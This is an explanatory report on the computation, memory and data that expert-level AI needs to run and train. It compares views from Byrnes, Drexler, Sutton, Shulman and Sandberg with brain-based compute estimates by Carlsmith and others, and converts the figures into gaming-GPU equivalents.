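# How much hardware expert-level AI needs, and how much better software can save

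## The question, the units and the main answers

The hardware requirements of artificial intelligence (AI) are the amounts of computation, memory and data that a machine needs to do a given kind of mental work. Nobody knows the minimum for work at the level of a human expert, and researchers have argued about it since at least the 1970s. Some think that ordinary computers have been fast enough for a long time and that people have yet to work out what to run on them. Others think that expert ability comes mainly from scale, meaning very large amounts of computation and data, and that better programming can reduce the requirements only so far. Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from enormous amounts of text by predicting what comes next, have given both sides new evidence, because they now do some expert work and researchers can estimate the resources used to build them.

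The answer matters for policy because it affects how easily governments could monitor artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full breadth of human mental ability. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work and how to make it safe, argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that if AGI can run only on a cluster of thousands of high-end chips, a government can find the cluster and watch it. If AGI can run on a gaming PC, monitoring is much harder. Byrnes also answers the objection that bigger systems will always beat smaller ones, so perhaps only the balance between them matters. He argues that the ability to cause a pandemic, for example, depends on an absolute level of skill, and he doubts that the owners of the big systems would use them to protect everyone from the small ones.

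### Running, training and discovering

The question of how much hardware expert-level AI needs can mean how much it takes to run a finished system, to train one, or to discover how to build one. We can infer little about training from an estimate for running, and neither estimate includes the failed experiments that came before.

Developers of current AI systems treat training a model and running it as separate stages. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first "pre-train" a model on a vast body of text, images or other data, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They then refine it with further training ("post-training"). Inference, the use of the finished model to produce answers, comes after that. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions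 of dollars, but someone who downloads a finished, published model pays none of that.

Discovery is the hardest of the three to quantify. A laboratory may run thousands of small experiments and discard nearly all of them. Some insights require no computation, because people reach them by thinking or by reading about the brain. No formula links the compute researchers use to the ideas they get, and much of the disagreement described below comes from different guesses about that link.

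### Units of hardware and software

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. People write these large totals in the form 2.7e24, which means 2.7 × 10^24. "Compute" is the field's informal word for computation, and sometimes for the chips that supply it. Training compute is the total FLOP that developers use once, to produce a model, and inference compute is the FLOP that the model uses each time someone runs it.

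A token is the piece of text that a language model reads or writes at one step, on average a little shorter than an English word. A model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts step by step to improve the output. The parameters must be in memory while the model runs, so a chip's memory, in gigabytes (GB), limits the size of model it can hold. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can read from this memory, and it is often the main limit on running a language model. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type first designed for computer graphics. Consumer hardware means a computer that an individual can buy, usually one with a single high-end gaming GPU.

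Software progress is any improvement in algorithms, training data or code that lowers the compute a given capability needs. To put software and hardware on one scale, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise to match the effect of a software change. If a new training method reaches with 1e21 FLOP a score that the old method reaches only with 4e21, its compute-equivalent gain is 4. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain, so a laboratory that doubles its chips and adopts the new method has eight times the effective compute it had before. This calculation assumes that the gain is the same at any amount of compute, which isn't true of scale-dependent improvements, whose gains grow as more compute is used.

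Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. It can be fast even when frontier progress, toward capabilities that no model has yet shown, is slow. One way to catch up is distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A harness is the software around a model that manages its tools, memory, repeated attempts and checks. Bengio and colleagues call much the same thing scaffolding, and they distinguish the model from the system that people use. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface and web access.

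### A worked example

The gap between training and running is easiest to see in numbers. What follows is arithmetic on a model of a common size among those that companies publish for download, with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. The standard estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is roughly the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation, another 4 FLOP. The rule leaves out some smaller computations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the rule counts only those. Here it gives 6 × 3e10 × 1.5e13 = 2.7e24 FLOP.

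Byrnes takes Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 gaming card as his reference and estimates that it performs at most 8.3e13 FLOP/s. At that speed, the training run would take 3.3e10 seconds, or roughly 1,000 years. The true time could be shorter, because the card does lower-precision arithmetic several times faster. It could also be longer, because real programs never keep a chip at full speed, and because such a run normally needs several hundred gigabytes of memory and the card has only 24 GB. No combination of these corrections would shorten the run to a human lifetime. Ten thousand such cards, sharing the work perfectly, would finish in a little over five weeks.

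Running the finished model, by contrast, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 6e10 FLOP. The card's arithmetic units could process nearly 1,400 tokens a second, but memory is the tighter limit. If the user stores each parameter in 4 bits, which slightly reduces accuracy, the model fills 15 GB and fits on the card. The chip has to read all 15 GB to generate each token, so its bandwidth of 1,000 GB/s limits it to about 67 tokens a second, which is still several times faster than people read.

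Together, the two halves of training use as much compute as writing 45 trillion tokens with the finished model. One card running day and night would need about 21,000 years to write them. Byrnes points out that such ratios look odd beside a person's. A brain does about 20 times as much computation between birth and becoming a twenty-year-old engineer's as it does in one year of the engineer's work. For AI, he cites the writer Holden Karnofsky's estimate that the same ratio is several hundred million. Byrnes has no explanation that satisfies him. He mentions one suggestion, that a human-sized brain would benefit from millions of years of learning, which evolution could not provide, but he doubts that this explains most of the difference. If machines could get near the human ratio, anyone with the hardware to run an expert-level system would be close to having the hardware to train it.

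Inference compute per task can also rise greatly while the model stays the same. Bengio and colleagues describe "reasoning systems", which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computation per question. A model that fits on a gaming card may therefore need seconds for one problem and hours for another, so an estimate of the hardware needed to run expert-level AI has to include how long the AI may think.

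### What counts as expert-level

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for nanotechnology who later worked on AI at Oxford, distinguished learning from competence in his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*. People call a child intelligent for being able to learn, and a senior expert intelligent for being able to solve hard problems. In principle, the expert could lose the ability to learn and still perform just as well. Learning and competence are also separate in machines, where developers train a model first and apply it afterwards.

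In this report, "expert-level" means competence, in the sense that a system matches a trained professional on a specified task under stated conditions. Examples of such tasks are reading a chest scan and finding the fault in a program. This is a lower standard than matching everything a professional does. A radiologist, for example, also learns new techniques and notices when a case doesn't fit the textbook. The lower standard is useful because it can be tested, but good test results can mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems match or exceed experts on standardised examinations in many subjects but fail at some basic tasks, and that such tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

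Some participants in the debate use a far more demanding standard. Byrnes asks what it takes to run a machine that does original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. His example in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. He emphasizes learning, where the machine works out how to do something it did not already know how to do. He grants that an enlarged language model might pass a weaker test of human parity by brute force. A system that meets the task standard therefore would not refute his claim, and even if true, his claim would not show that today's methods can do expert tasks on small machines.

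### Hardware is sufficient and ideas are missing

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote in his introductory essay *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (last revised in 2007) that he thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has gone further. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably get human-equivalent thinking out of a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that the best humans could manage might be AGI on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes found no written argument for either claim, and he passes on a good objection to the first: a few operations on every pixel of a live video feed would already exceed the speed of a 286. The chip can also address only 16 megabytes of memory, which Byrnes suspects is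 too little to hold the knowledge needed. More relevant here is Yudkowsky's guess that people might need a hundred years, or a thousand, to get close to the limit in his second claim. Someone could agree with him and still expect that who has the best AI will depend on hardware for the rest of the century.

Byrnes bases his own version on the brain. The human cortex, he writes in *Foom & Doom 1*, is a more or less uniform learning algorithm, built from about 100 million repeating units. Its design has to fit in a rather small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet this one design, unmodified, enabled people to develop farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists and that nobody has found it. In his view, language models lack this core, and their developers compensate with enormous amounts of compute and research labour.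 He does not expect language models ever to reach superintelligence. He expects that once someone finds the core, a single gaming GPU will be enough even for training, and that between 0 and 30 person-years of research will separate the first impressive results from superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast built around language models, puts the research needed for the same step at millions of person-years.

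Nobody has found the algorithm yet, despite the money to be made from it, and Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies with great profit potential. But he points to a few simple ideas that came late, such as wheels on suitcases, and compares the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have failed to prove for well over a century and which might still have a short proof. The cortex shows that an efficient learning algorithm exists in living tissue, but not how long people will take to find it or how well it would run on silicon. Byrnes acknowledges that the algorithm may suit one kind of machinery much better than another.

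### The parts exist and need joining

Drexler's answer starts from how AI gets built. In his 2018 talk he described AI development as a stream of research that produces systems for particular tasks, which he calls services. Go programs had already passed human level, and he said that programs that design parts of neural networks had too. He expected other services to follow piecemeal until they covered practically every human task. The most important service is the development of new services. He called the end point comprehensive AI services and said that "comprehensive" plays the same role there as "general" does in AGI. His model case is a translation program with a deep knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives. It would be superhuman at translation but would still only turn one string of characters into another.

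Drexler gave no hardware figure in the talk, so the following conclusion about hardware is an inference. If expert work divides into parts, the machine only needs to be large enough for the hardest part, not the whole profession. A calculator or a database can handle some of the parts with almost no computing power. What remains is largely the engineering work of building and joining components.

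Byrnes expects no one to do this engineering. Economists, he writes in *Foom & Doom 1*, expect people to do development work for each new application, while researchers who focus on language models expect AI systems to do it. He points out that the world's 8 billion people share essentially one brain design, and a person who wants to take up industrial design can learn it. Seven years earlier, Drexler thought general learning algorithms very plausible, but asked what one would train a single learner to do if the list included organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots. He could see no one goal that made these a single task. Both men think a general learner is possible, but they disagree about whether it would remove the need to build for each task.

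### General methods with more compute and data win

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, made the early case for hardware in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, an essay of the mid-1970s. He compared the computers of the day with nervous systems and found them hopelessly underpowered. He thought this was distorting AI research, because people spent their effort working around the shortage. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), drew a similar lesson from the history of AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built human knowledge into their programs and gained by it for a while, but the general methods of search and learning overtook those programs as computation got cheaper. Sutton's claim is partly about software, since he holds that the software worth having is the kind that keeps improving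 with more compute.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) compared language models of many sizes and found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls as a power of the training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Each doubling of compute therefore lowers the loss by about 3.4 percent, and halving the loss takes about a millionfold increase in compute. The trend is dependable, but it does not show how low the loss must be for a model to work as a lawyer. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. With the same compute, a model a quarter of the size did better when trained on about four times as much text, so research on scaling itself produced a software gain.

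Byrnes uses the 2020 paper to argue against the conclusion people usually draw from it. *Foom & Doom 1* points out that the paper also shows different curves for an older network design and for the transformer, the design that now dominates. Byrnes infers that a new kind of algorithm would have its own curve, which can't be predicted from today's curves. The inference is fair, but it only removes a reason to think that expert-level AI must need a lot of hardware and gives no reason to expect that it will need little.

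Developers, meanwhile, have kept buying hardware. They have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to Bengio and colleagues. The same report says that earlier improvements came largely from larger models and from more data and computing power in initial training, while recent ones have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. These newer methods also need compute, so the change mostly redirects spending rather than ending it.

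### The hardware overhang

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg asked what would follow if software, rather than hardware, were holding AI back. The conference paper begins with an argument from Moravec and Ray Solomonoff, another pioneer of the field. The argument is that computers more powerful than the human brain will be cheap within several decades and that programmers will then probably produce human-level AI within two more decades, so it will probably arrive before 2060.

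In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his summary of their talk, Sandberg thought the first step was quite plausible and the second was the weak one, since having good hardware does not mean knowing how to use it. Faster machines had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often brought larger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not risen as radically. Sandberg suggested that ideas arrive in sequence, so 10,000 people researching something for one year probably cannot do better than 1,000 people researching it for ten.

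What happens next depends on whether hardware or software is the bottleneck. If it is hardware, the first human-level AI appears as soon as its makers can barely afford the machine, little computing power is left over for more copies, and growth afterwards keeps pace with the hardware. If it is software, hardware goes on improving for years after it is sufficient, and whoever finds the missing idea can immediately run many copies, or fast ones, or large ones. Sandberg calls this surplus of computing power a hardware overhang. In an invented example, if the price of computation halves every two years and the idea comes twenty years late, the budget for one machine buys about 1,000. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, an early AI-safety organisation, similarly argued that by the time someone has designed the software, the hardware may be able to run it far faster than a human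 thinks.

Sandberg concluded that pessimists about software should expect a late and very sharp transition, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth one. A sharp transition would leave most societies unprepared. He raised the idea of slowing Moore's law, the long trend towards denser and cheaper chips, but questioned whether anyone would want to.

The worked example above weakens the hardware-limited half of this argument, which assumes that the first system takes up nearly all the hardware its makers have. Present-day models take far more hardware to train than to run, so the 10,000 cards that trained the 30-billion-parameter model could run 10,000 copies of it as soon as they finished. Any system like this comes with some overhang, whichever bottleneck came first. On the other half, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that getting AGI sooner might be safer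 because less spare hardware would be waiting for it. Byrnes answers that the surplus has already built up, since the chips are already out in the world.

### Software and compute are complements

Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. If software and hardware are complements, it makes little sense to ask which matters more. The history of computer vision fits this view well. Researchers had the basic design of the convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, by the end of the 1980s. It took over the field only after 2012, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used two gaming GPUs to train a large one on more than a million labelled photographs and won a leading recognition contest by a wide margin. The data and the cheap computation were new. Shulman and Sandberg wrote in 2010, too early to take this result into account.

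The complement view makes two separate claims, and evidence for one need not support the other. The first is that software improvements help more on large machines, so a technique that helps little on a gaming card may help a lot on a cluster. The second is that researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to improvements, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would eventually find fewer improvements.

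A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues against Byrnes that even if a new paradigm exists, it will probably first work at massive scale, before anyone has made it efficient. More than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody with a much bigger cluster should be able to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, though the commenter adds that this depends on how hard it is to scale a method up compared with improving it. Byrnes had answered a similar point two years earlier, arguing that people tinker far more on small clusters than on giant ones, so a start-up or a university group might well find the new algorithm and bring it to human level with the machines at hand. Settling the disagreement requires evidence about how quickly the compute a method needs falls after it first works, which researchers can measure for existing methods.

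### What each answer predicts

The four answers lead to different expectations about what happens when software improves on fixed hardware, and when hardware grows but the methods stay fixed. Researchers can partly observe both situations. The table gives one reading of what each answer implies for them. Byrnes states some of the expectations in the first row himself, and most of the others are inferences.

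| Answer | Fixed hardware, better software | Fixed methods, more hardware | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware is sufficient and ideas are missing | Little change for a long time, then a new method that trains and runs on one consumer machine | Language models improve but stop short of open-ended work without human help | Enlarged language models do such work |
| The parts need joining | Large gains from tools and harnesses around an unchanged model; small specialised models match large general ones on their own tasks | Smaller gains than better assembly brings | A larger model with no special harness regularly beats the assembled system |
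| General methods with more compute and data win | Gains that taper off, with hand-built tricks soon obsolete | Steady and predictable improvement | Small machines keep pace with the frontier for years without help from larger models |
| Software and compute are complements | Gains that slow down as experiments run short of compute | Gains that shrink until someone finds methods to suit the new scale | Software gains are equally large at every scale, and laboratories with few chips find as many of them |

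The view in the first row is the hardest to test, because its holders expect a long wait without a breakthrough. Its claim that language models have a ceiling is easier to test, and Byrnes accepted in 2025 that we would probably find out quite soon whether it is right.

The most familiar evidence is a cheap model that matches the best model of a year or two before. This is consistent with every row of the table. It shows catch-up progress, and the cheap model may owe part of its ability to an expensive one. Bengio and colleagues describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used the outputs of its R1 model to fine-tune another model, V3, reportedly for about 10,000 dollars. That sum leaves out the pre-training of V3 and everything DeepSeek spent on R1.

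## Estimates of processing power from the human brain

People do expert work with their brains, so a computer with as much processing power as a brain could do it too, given the right program. The smallest machine that could do the work therefore needs no more processing power than that. This limit doesn't apply to today's methods, because a language model works differently from a brain. It could need a million times as much computation if its method is worse, or far less if its method is better suited to some task, as happened with chess.

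Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares the problem to building a bridge out of bricks when you have only ever seen a steel one. You can work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel and become confident that 100,000 are enough, but you still don't know whether far fewer would do. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than 30 experts. One of them, Paul Christiano, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of the brain. If he is right, the upper bound is also close to the minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

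In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes has limited sympathy for the view that machines will become far more efficient than brains because evolution did little to select for programming or invention. He mostly rejects the opposite view, that machines will stay far less efficient for a long time because programmers can't easily copy the brain's finely tuned machinery. He guesses that leaving out irrelevant functions such as smell would save a factor of about two. He is less sure how much a chip would save by avoiding the limits of biological material. For example, he thinks the whole cerebellum, which holds more than half of the brain's neurons, is a workaround for slow nerve signals, a problem chips don't have.

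### From synapses to FLOP/s

Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. What Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method counts these events and asks how much arithmetic would reproduce the effect of each one:

FLOP/s ≈ synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

Most estimates put the number of synapses between 1e14 and 1e15. For the average firing rate, Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Many earlier writers assumed about 100, which is more than the brain's energy supply allows. A 2003 study by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated from energy use that cortical neurons fire about 0.16 times a second, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings tend to give higher rates, perhaps because electrodes miss the less active cells.

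The third term depends on what a spike does. In the simplest model, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount called the synaptic weight. A computer can do this with one addition, or 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. Real synapses are more complicated because channels in the cell membrane open and close over several milliseconds. One published estimate for computing that process is 40 FLOP. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP as his high figure to leave some room for whatever else the simple model omits.

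The low values multiply to 1e14 × 0.1 × 1 = 1e13 FLOP/s, and the high values to 1e15 × 1 × 100 = 1e17 FLOP/s.

This only covers the arrival of signals. A computer must also work out whether each neuron fires, and it may have to repeat that calculation many times a second even when nothing happens. Carlsmith allows each neuron between 100 FLOP/s, for the kind of unit used in artificial neural networks, and a million, for a classic model of the electrical currents in the cell. With about 1e11 neurons, the total again comes to between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s. He allows up to another 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which changes the synapses, though he regards this as one of the largest uncertainties. He expects other kinds of signalling, such as hormone-like chemicals that drift between cells, to add little, because most are slower or less precisely targeted.

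He thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required at under 10 percent. Both figures assume that the machine has enough memory and bandwidth, so they can't show on their own that a particular computer would be sufficient.

### Where the range could be wrong

The two ends of this range differ by a factor of 10,000 but rest on the same assumptions, so the range is less cautious than its width suggests. The largest assumption is that a synapse needs no computation when no spike arrives. If the computer updated every synapse each millisecond, as some brain simulations do, even 1 FLOP per update would bring the total to between 1e17 and 1e18 FLOP/s.

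A single neuron may also do more computation than the simple models include. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. Carlsmith estimates that running their network takes about 1e10 FLOP/s. If every neuron in the brain needed as much, the total would be about 1e21 FLOP/s. But a much smaller network might have imitated the simulation as well, so these figures may be too high.

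Other considerations suggest a lower figure. Suppose engineers who didn't know how computer chips work used the same method to estimate the power of a V100, a data-centre chip. It has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times a second. Counting 1 FLOP per transistor per tick, the engineers would estimate 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 1e14 FLOP/s the chip actually delivers. Brains may contain the same kind of waste. One modelling study suggests that about ten variables can describe the joint activity of a local network of thousands of neurons, perhaps because single neurons are so unreliable that the brain uses many to do the work of one.

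Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger, but warns that the people he talked to may already have leaned that way. An informal poll at a workshop on whole brain emulation, which aims to copy a brain in software, gave a much higher estimate, between 1e18 and 1e25 FLOP/s. Copying a brain is harder than matching its abilities, and the workshop's attendees were also a selected group.

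Gaps in neuroscience also limit how confident we can be in any of these numbers. Biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor, in which they could observe and manipulate everything, and still could not recover how it processes information. These failures show that nobody has yet tested the formula on a complete nervous system, even a tiny one, but they don't show that the brain needs more computation than Carlsmith allows.

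### Byrnes's lower figure

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's formula and revises each term downwards. He prefers 1e14 synapses to 1e15, since the higher count seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and from a calculation that treated all neurons like the large, richly connected cells of the cortex. He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better average than 1. He accepts 1 FLOP per spike, but cites a model in which the branches of a neuron do little more than combine signals with ANDs and ORs, which would take much less than 1 FLOP.

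Byrnes then argues that nobody needs to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. He gives the example of a program that reproduced the 1990 Super Nintendo console perfectly but had trouble running at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, although the console itself ran at about 3 megahertz. Less faithful programs had run the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. He would similarly reduce the estimate for the brain by a factor of perhaps 100, because programmers who understood what the brain's algorithm does could write it directly for a chip. He admits that he doesn't justify the size of this factor.

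Byrnes settles on 1e14 FLOP/s as a "very conservative upper bound". Multiplying his preferred values gives 1e13, and the factor of 100 would reduce that to 1e11, so the bound has a thousandfold margin. It is close to the 8.3e13 FLOP/s of the RTX 4090, the gaming card from the worked example in the previous section. He therefore puts the probability that one gaming PC with this card could run a human-level system, by his demanding von Neumann standard, at human speed at 75 percent. He gives an 85 percent probability that a high-end gaming PC of 2033 could run such a system at no less than a fifth of human speed. Both forecasts apply about three years after people widely know how to build such a system, which gives them time to make it efficient. The forecasts don't cover how large the first one would be.

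He assigns the remaining 25 percent to possible errors of a thousandfold or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, make up for it with scale, and fail to find it within the next few years. He lists unknown unknowns next, then the possibility that his separate estimate of the brain's memory is badly confused. He gives little weight to the possibility that the first working algorithm will combine a small essential part with a lot of unnecessary computation, because he thinks someone would soon remove the excess. In 2024 he added corrections on memory to the post but did not change either probability.

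The first of these doubts matters most for the wider question. Estimating from the brain means assuming that people will find methods about as good as the brain's. If they find worse methods that still work, the estimate could be correct for brains but not help predict how much processing power the machines people build will need.

When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate of 108 forecasters on the website Metaculus was that a machine at human parity would need 3e17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, which is 3,000 times his own bound. He suspected that many of them had looked at the AI of the day, which was not yet at human level, and concluded that it needed to be bigger. Metaculus also used the weaker test, which he thought an enlarged language model might pass by brute force. The forecasters could therefore be right about the first machine to pass even if Byrnes was right that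 an efficient one needs far less.

Byrnes found only one forecaster who gave a specific reason for such high numbers, the physicist Anthony Aguirre. He argued from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which by one calculation allows at most about 2e22 irreversible operations per second. If evolution had brought neurons within a factor of a hundred or so of that limit, the brain would be doing far more computation than estimated from synapse counts. Byrnes sees no reason to believe it did. Much of a neuron's energy goes into sending spikes along its output fibre, which moves information but does no computation.

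### Comparing a machine with part of a brain

Eric Drexler avoids counting synapses in his 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, which develops the ideas of the 2018 talk described earlier. He takes a task that a machine already does about as well as people, guesses what fraction of the brain people use for it, and scales up. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. Drexler's standard of comparison is a machine that does one petaflop per second, or 1e15 FLOP/s, and he calculates a ratio:

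R = (fraction of the brain the task uses) ÷ (fraction of the petaflop machine the task uses)

If R is greater than 1, the petaflop machine has more capacity than the brain, at least as measured by that task.

One of Drexler's examples is Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system that Baidu presented in 2015. He credits it with near-human accuracy in transcribing English and Mandarin. It needs about 1e9 FLOP/s to keep up with one speaker, a millionth of the petaflop machine's speed. He guesses that the cortical areas that handle hearing and meaning make up more than 1 percent of the brain. He supposes that transcribing as well as Deep Speech 2 takes a tenth of that 1 percent, or a thousandth of the brain. R is then 1e-3 ÷ 1e-6 = 1,000. By this measure, about 1e12 FLOP/s would match a whole brain.

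Drexler's other comparisons include image recognition and machine translation. Carlsmith reports that all of them give values of R between 10 and 1,000. Drexler concludes that a petaflop machine probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw capacity.

The weak step is the fraction of the brain that a task uses, which nobody has measured. But the result leaves a lot of room for error. For R to fall to 1 in the speech example, Drexler's guess would have to be a thousand times too high, with transcription using only a millionth of the brain, or about 1e8 synapses.

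But the fraction may not be well defined. The method works best if each part of the brain does one job, and several of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted thought that this is not how the brain works. In mice, the animal's own movements show up in the activity of the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing there. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in the same area in monkeys, and the image on the screen explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing in only about half of them. Something similar must be true of speech. While people listen, they also recognise who is talking, notice the tone of voice and work out what the speaker wants. Deep Speech 2 does none of this, and it did worse than people in Baidu's own tests on noisy recordings. If we attribute only a small part of the tissue to transcription, we have no measurement of how much computation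 the other functions need.

Scaling up from the retina is one way to check these estimates, because scientists know its size and broadly what it does. Moravec treated it as a million output cells, each signaling edges and motion ten times a second, with 100 calculations per signal, for a total of 1e9 calculations a second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, volume, energy or synapses, so the whole brain would perform between 1e12 and 1e15 calculations a second. Recent neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells take far more computation. When Carlsmith scaled up two of these in the same way, he got between 1e16 and 1e20 FLOP/s.

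Most of that spread comes from different choices about what counts as the retina's function. Finding edges takes little computation, while reproducing every spike takes a lot. For expert work, the less demanding standard seems closer to what we want, since a radiologist isn't required to produce a particular pattern of spikes. But it risks leaving out things the brain does that turn out to matter. Carlsmith gives functional estimates less weight than the synapse count, and Drexler's petaflop estimate is best treated as independent but weak support for a similar number.

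### Sparse circuits on dense chips

All of these figures treat every FLOP as equally useful. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that this is a mistake for GPUs. Byrnes attributes a similar objection to Jacob Cannell, who has written about brains and AI and argued that training a human-level system would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory.

The brain is a sparse network. Most pairs of nearby neurons have no connection, and most connections are inactive at any moment. A GPU reaches its top speed on dense arithmetic, where it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. To run a sparse network that way, it has to fill the gaps with zeros and multiply those too. The commenter accepts 1e14 synaptic spikes per second as a fair estimate for the brain. But the grid has at least ten places for every real synapse, which makes 1e15 entries, and the GPU would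 have to process them all about 100 times a second to register the spikes. That takes 1e17 FLOP/s.

The commenter also raises memory bandwidth. A GPU is efficient when it can fetch a number from memory once and use it many times, for instance to serve many users together. A single simulated brain would use each synaptic weight only once per step, so each operation would need a new weight from memory. At roughly one byte per operation, 1e14 operations a second require reading 1e14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can read 1e12, so bandwidth alone would require 100 cards, even without the padding.

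Carlsmith had noticed the assumption behind the first point. His budget leaves out idle synapses, although he wrote that current neural networks waste computation on zeros. He considered this an engineering problem that some new chips were already designed to reduce, not something fundamental to what the brain does.

Byrnes answers that the objection assumes the program would copy the brain's wiring. In a reply to another commenter, he pointed out that if the brain represents an idea by a random scattering of active neurons, a programmer could give the idea a serial number instead. A program might need one simple function in place of each minicolumn, a closely connected unit of about 100 neurons.

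Byrnes also doubts that the sparse design saves the brain any computation. He compares the brain with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A forward and a backward pass through GPT-3 takes perhaps 3e11 FLOP. If the cortex runs at 1e14 FLOP/s, a tenth of it deals with language and similar concepts, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, then the brain uses 3e12 FLOP per thought, ten times as much as GPT-3. The commenter redid the calculation with 1e13 FLOP/s for the brain and a higher FLOP count for GPT-3, and found the two about equal.

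Both versions of the calculation count against the idea that the brain gets dramatically more thinking out of each FLOP. But like Drexler's method, both depend on knowing what share of the brain does the same work as the machine. They also assume that one pass through GPT-3 is worth about as much as one human thought. The commenter thought that GPT-3 should be compared with the language areas alone, and that humans have the advantage because the brain has much more besides. Byrnes attributes the advantage to the learning algorithm. The objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that a gaming card could run a brain-like network as it stands. We can't yet tell whether it also applies to a program that does the same work in another way, because nobody has written one.

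The table converts the estimates into gaming cards, at 8.3e13 FLOP/s each and with no allowance for memory.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | RTX 4090 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of the range | 1e13 | about one eighth |
| Byrnes, upper bound | 1e14 | 1.2 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 1e15 | 12 |
| Drexler, probably enough | 1e15 | 12 |
| Dense copy of a sparse brain | 1e17 | 1,200 |
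| Metaculus median | 3e17 | 3,600 |
| Carlsmith, under 10 percent chance that more is needed | 1e21 | 12 million |

The second row describes a machine that could fit in a bedroom, and the fifth describes a small data centre. A large company could afford either, but the difference matters a great deal for monitoring.

### The computation in a lifetime of learning

A brain that can do expert work has spent decades learning, so one can estimate the computation needed for training by multiplying the brain's speed by the time it spent learning. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, did this in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. She multiplied 1e15 FLOP/s by about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get her lifetime anchor of 1e24 FLOP. Byrnes's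 1e14 FLOP/s and 20 years would give 6e22 FLOP.

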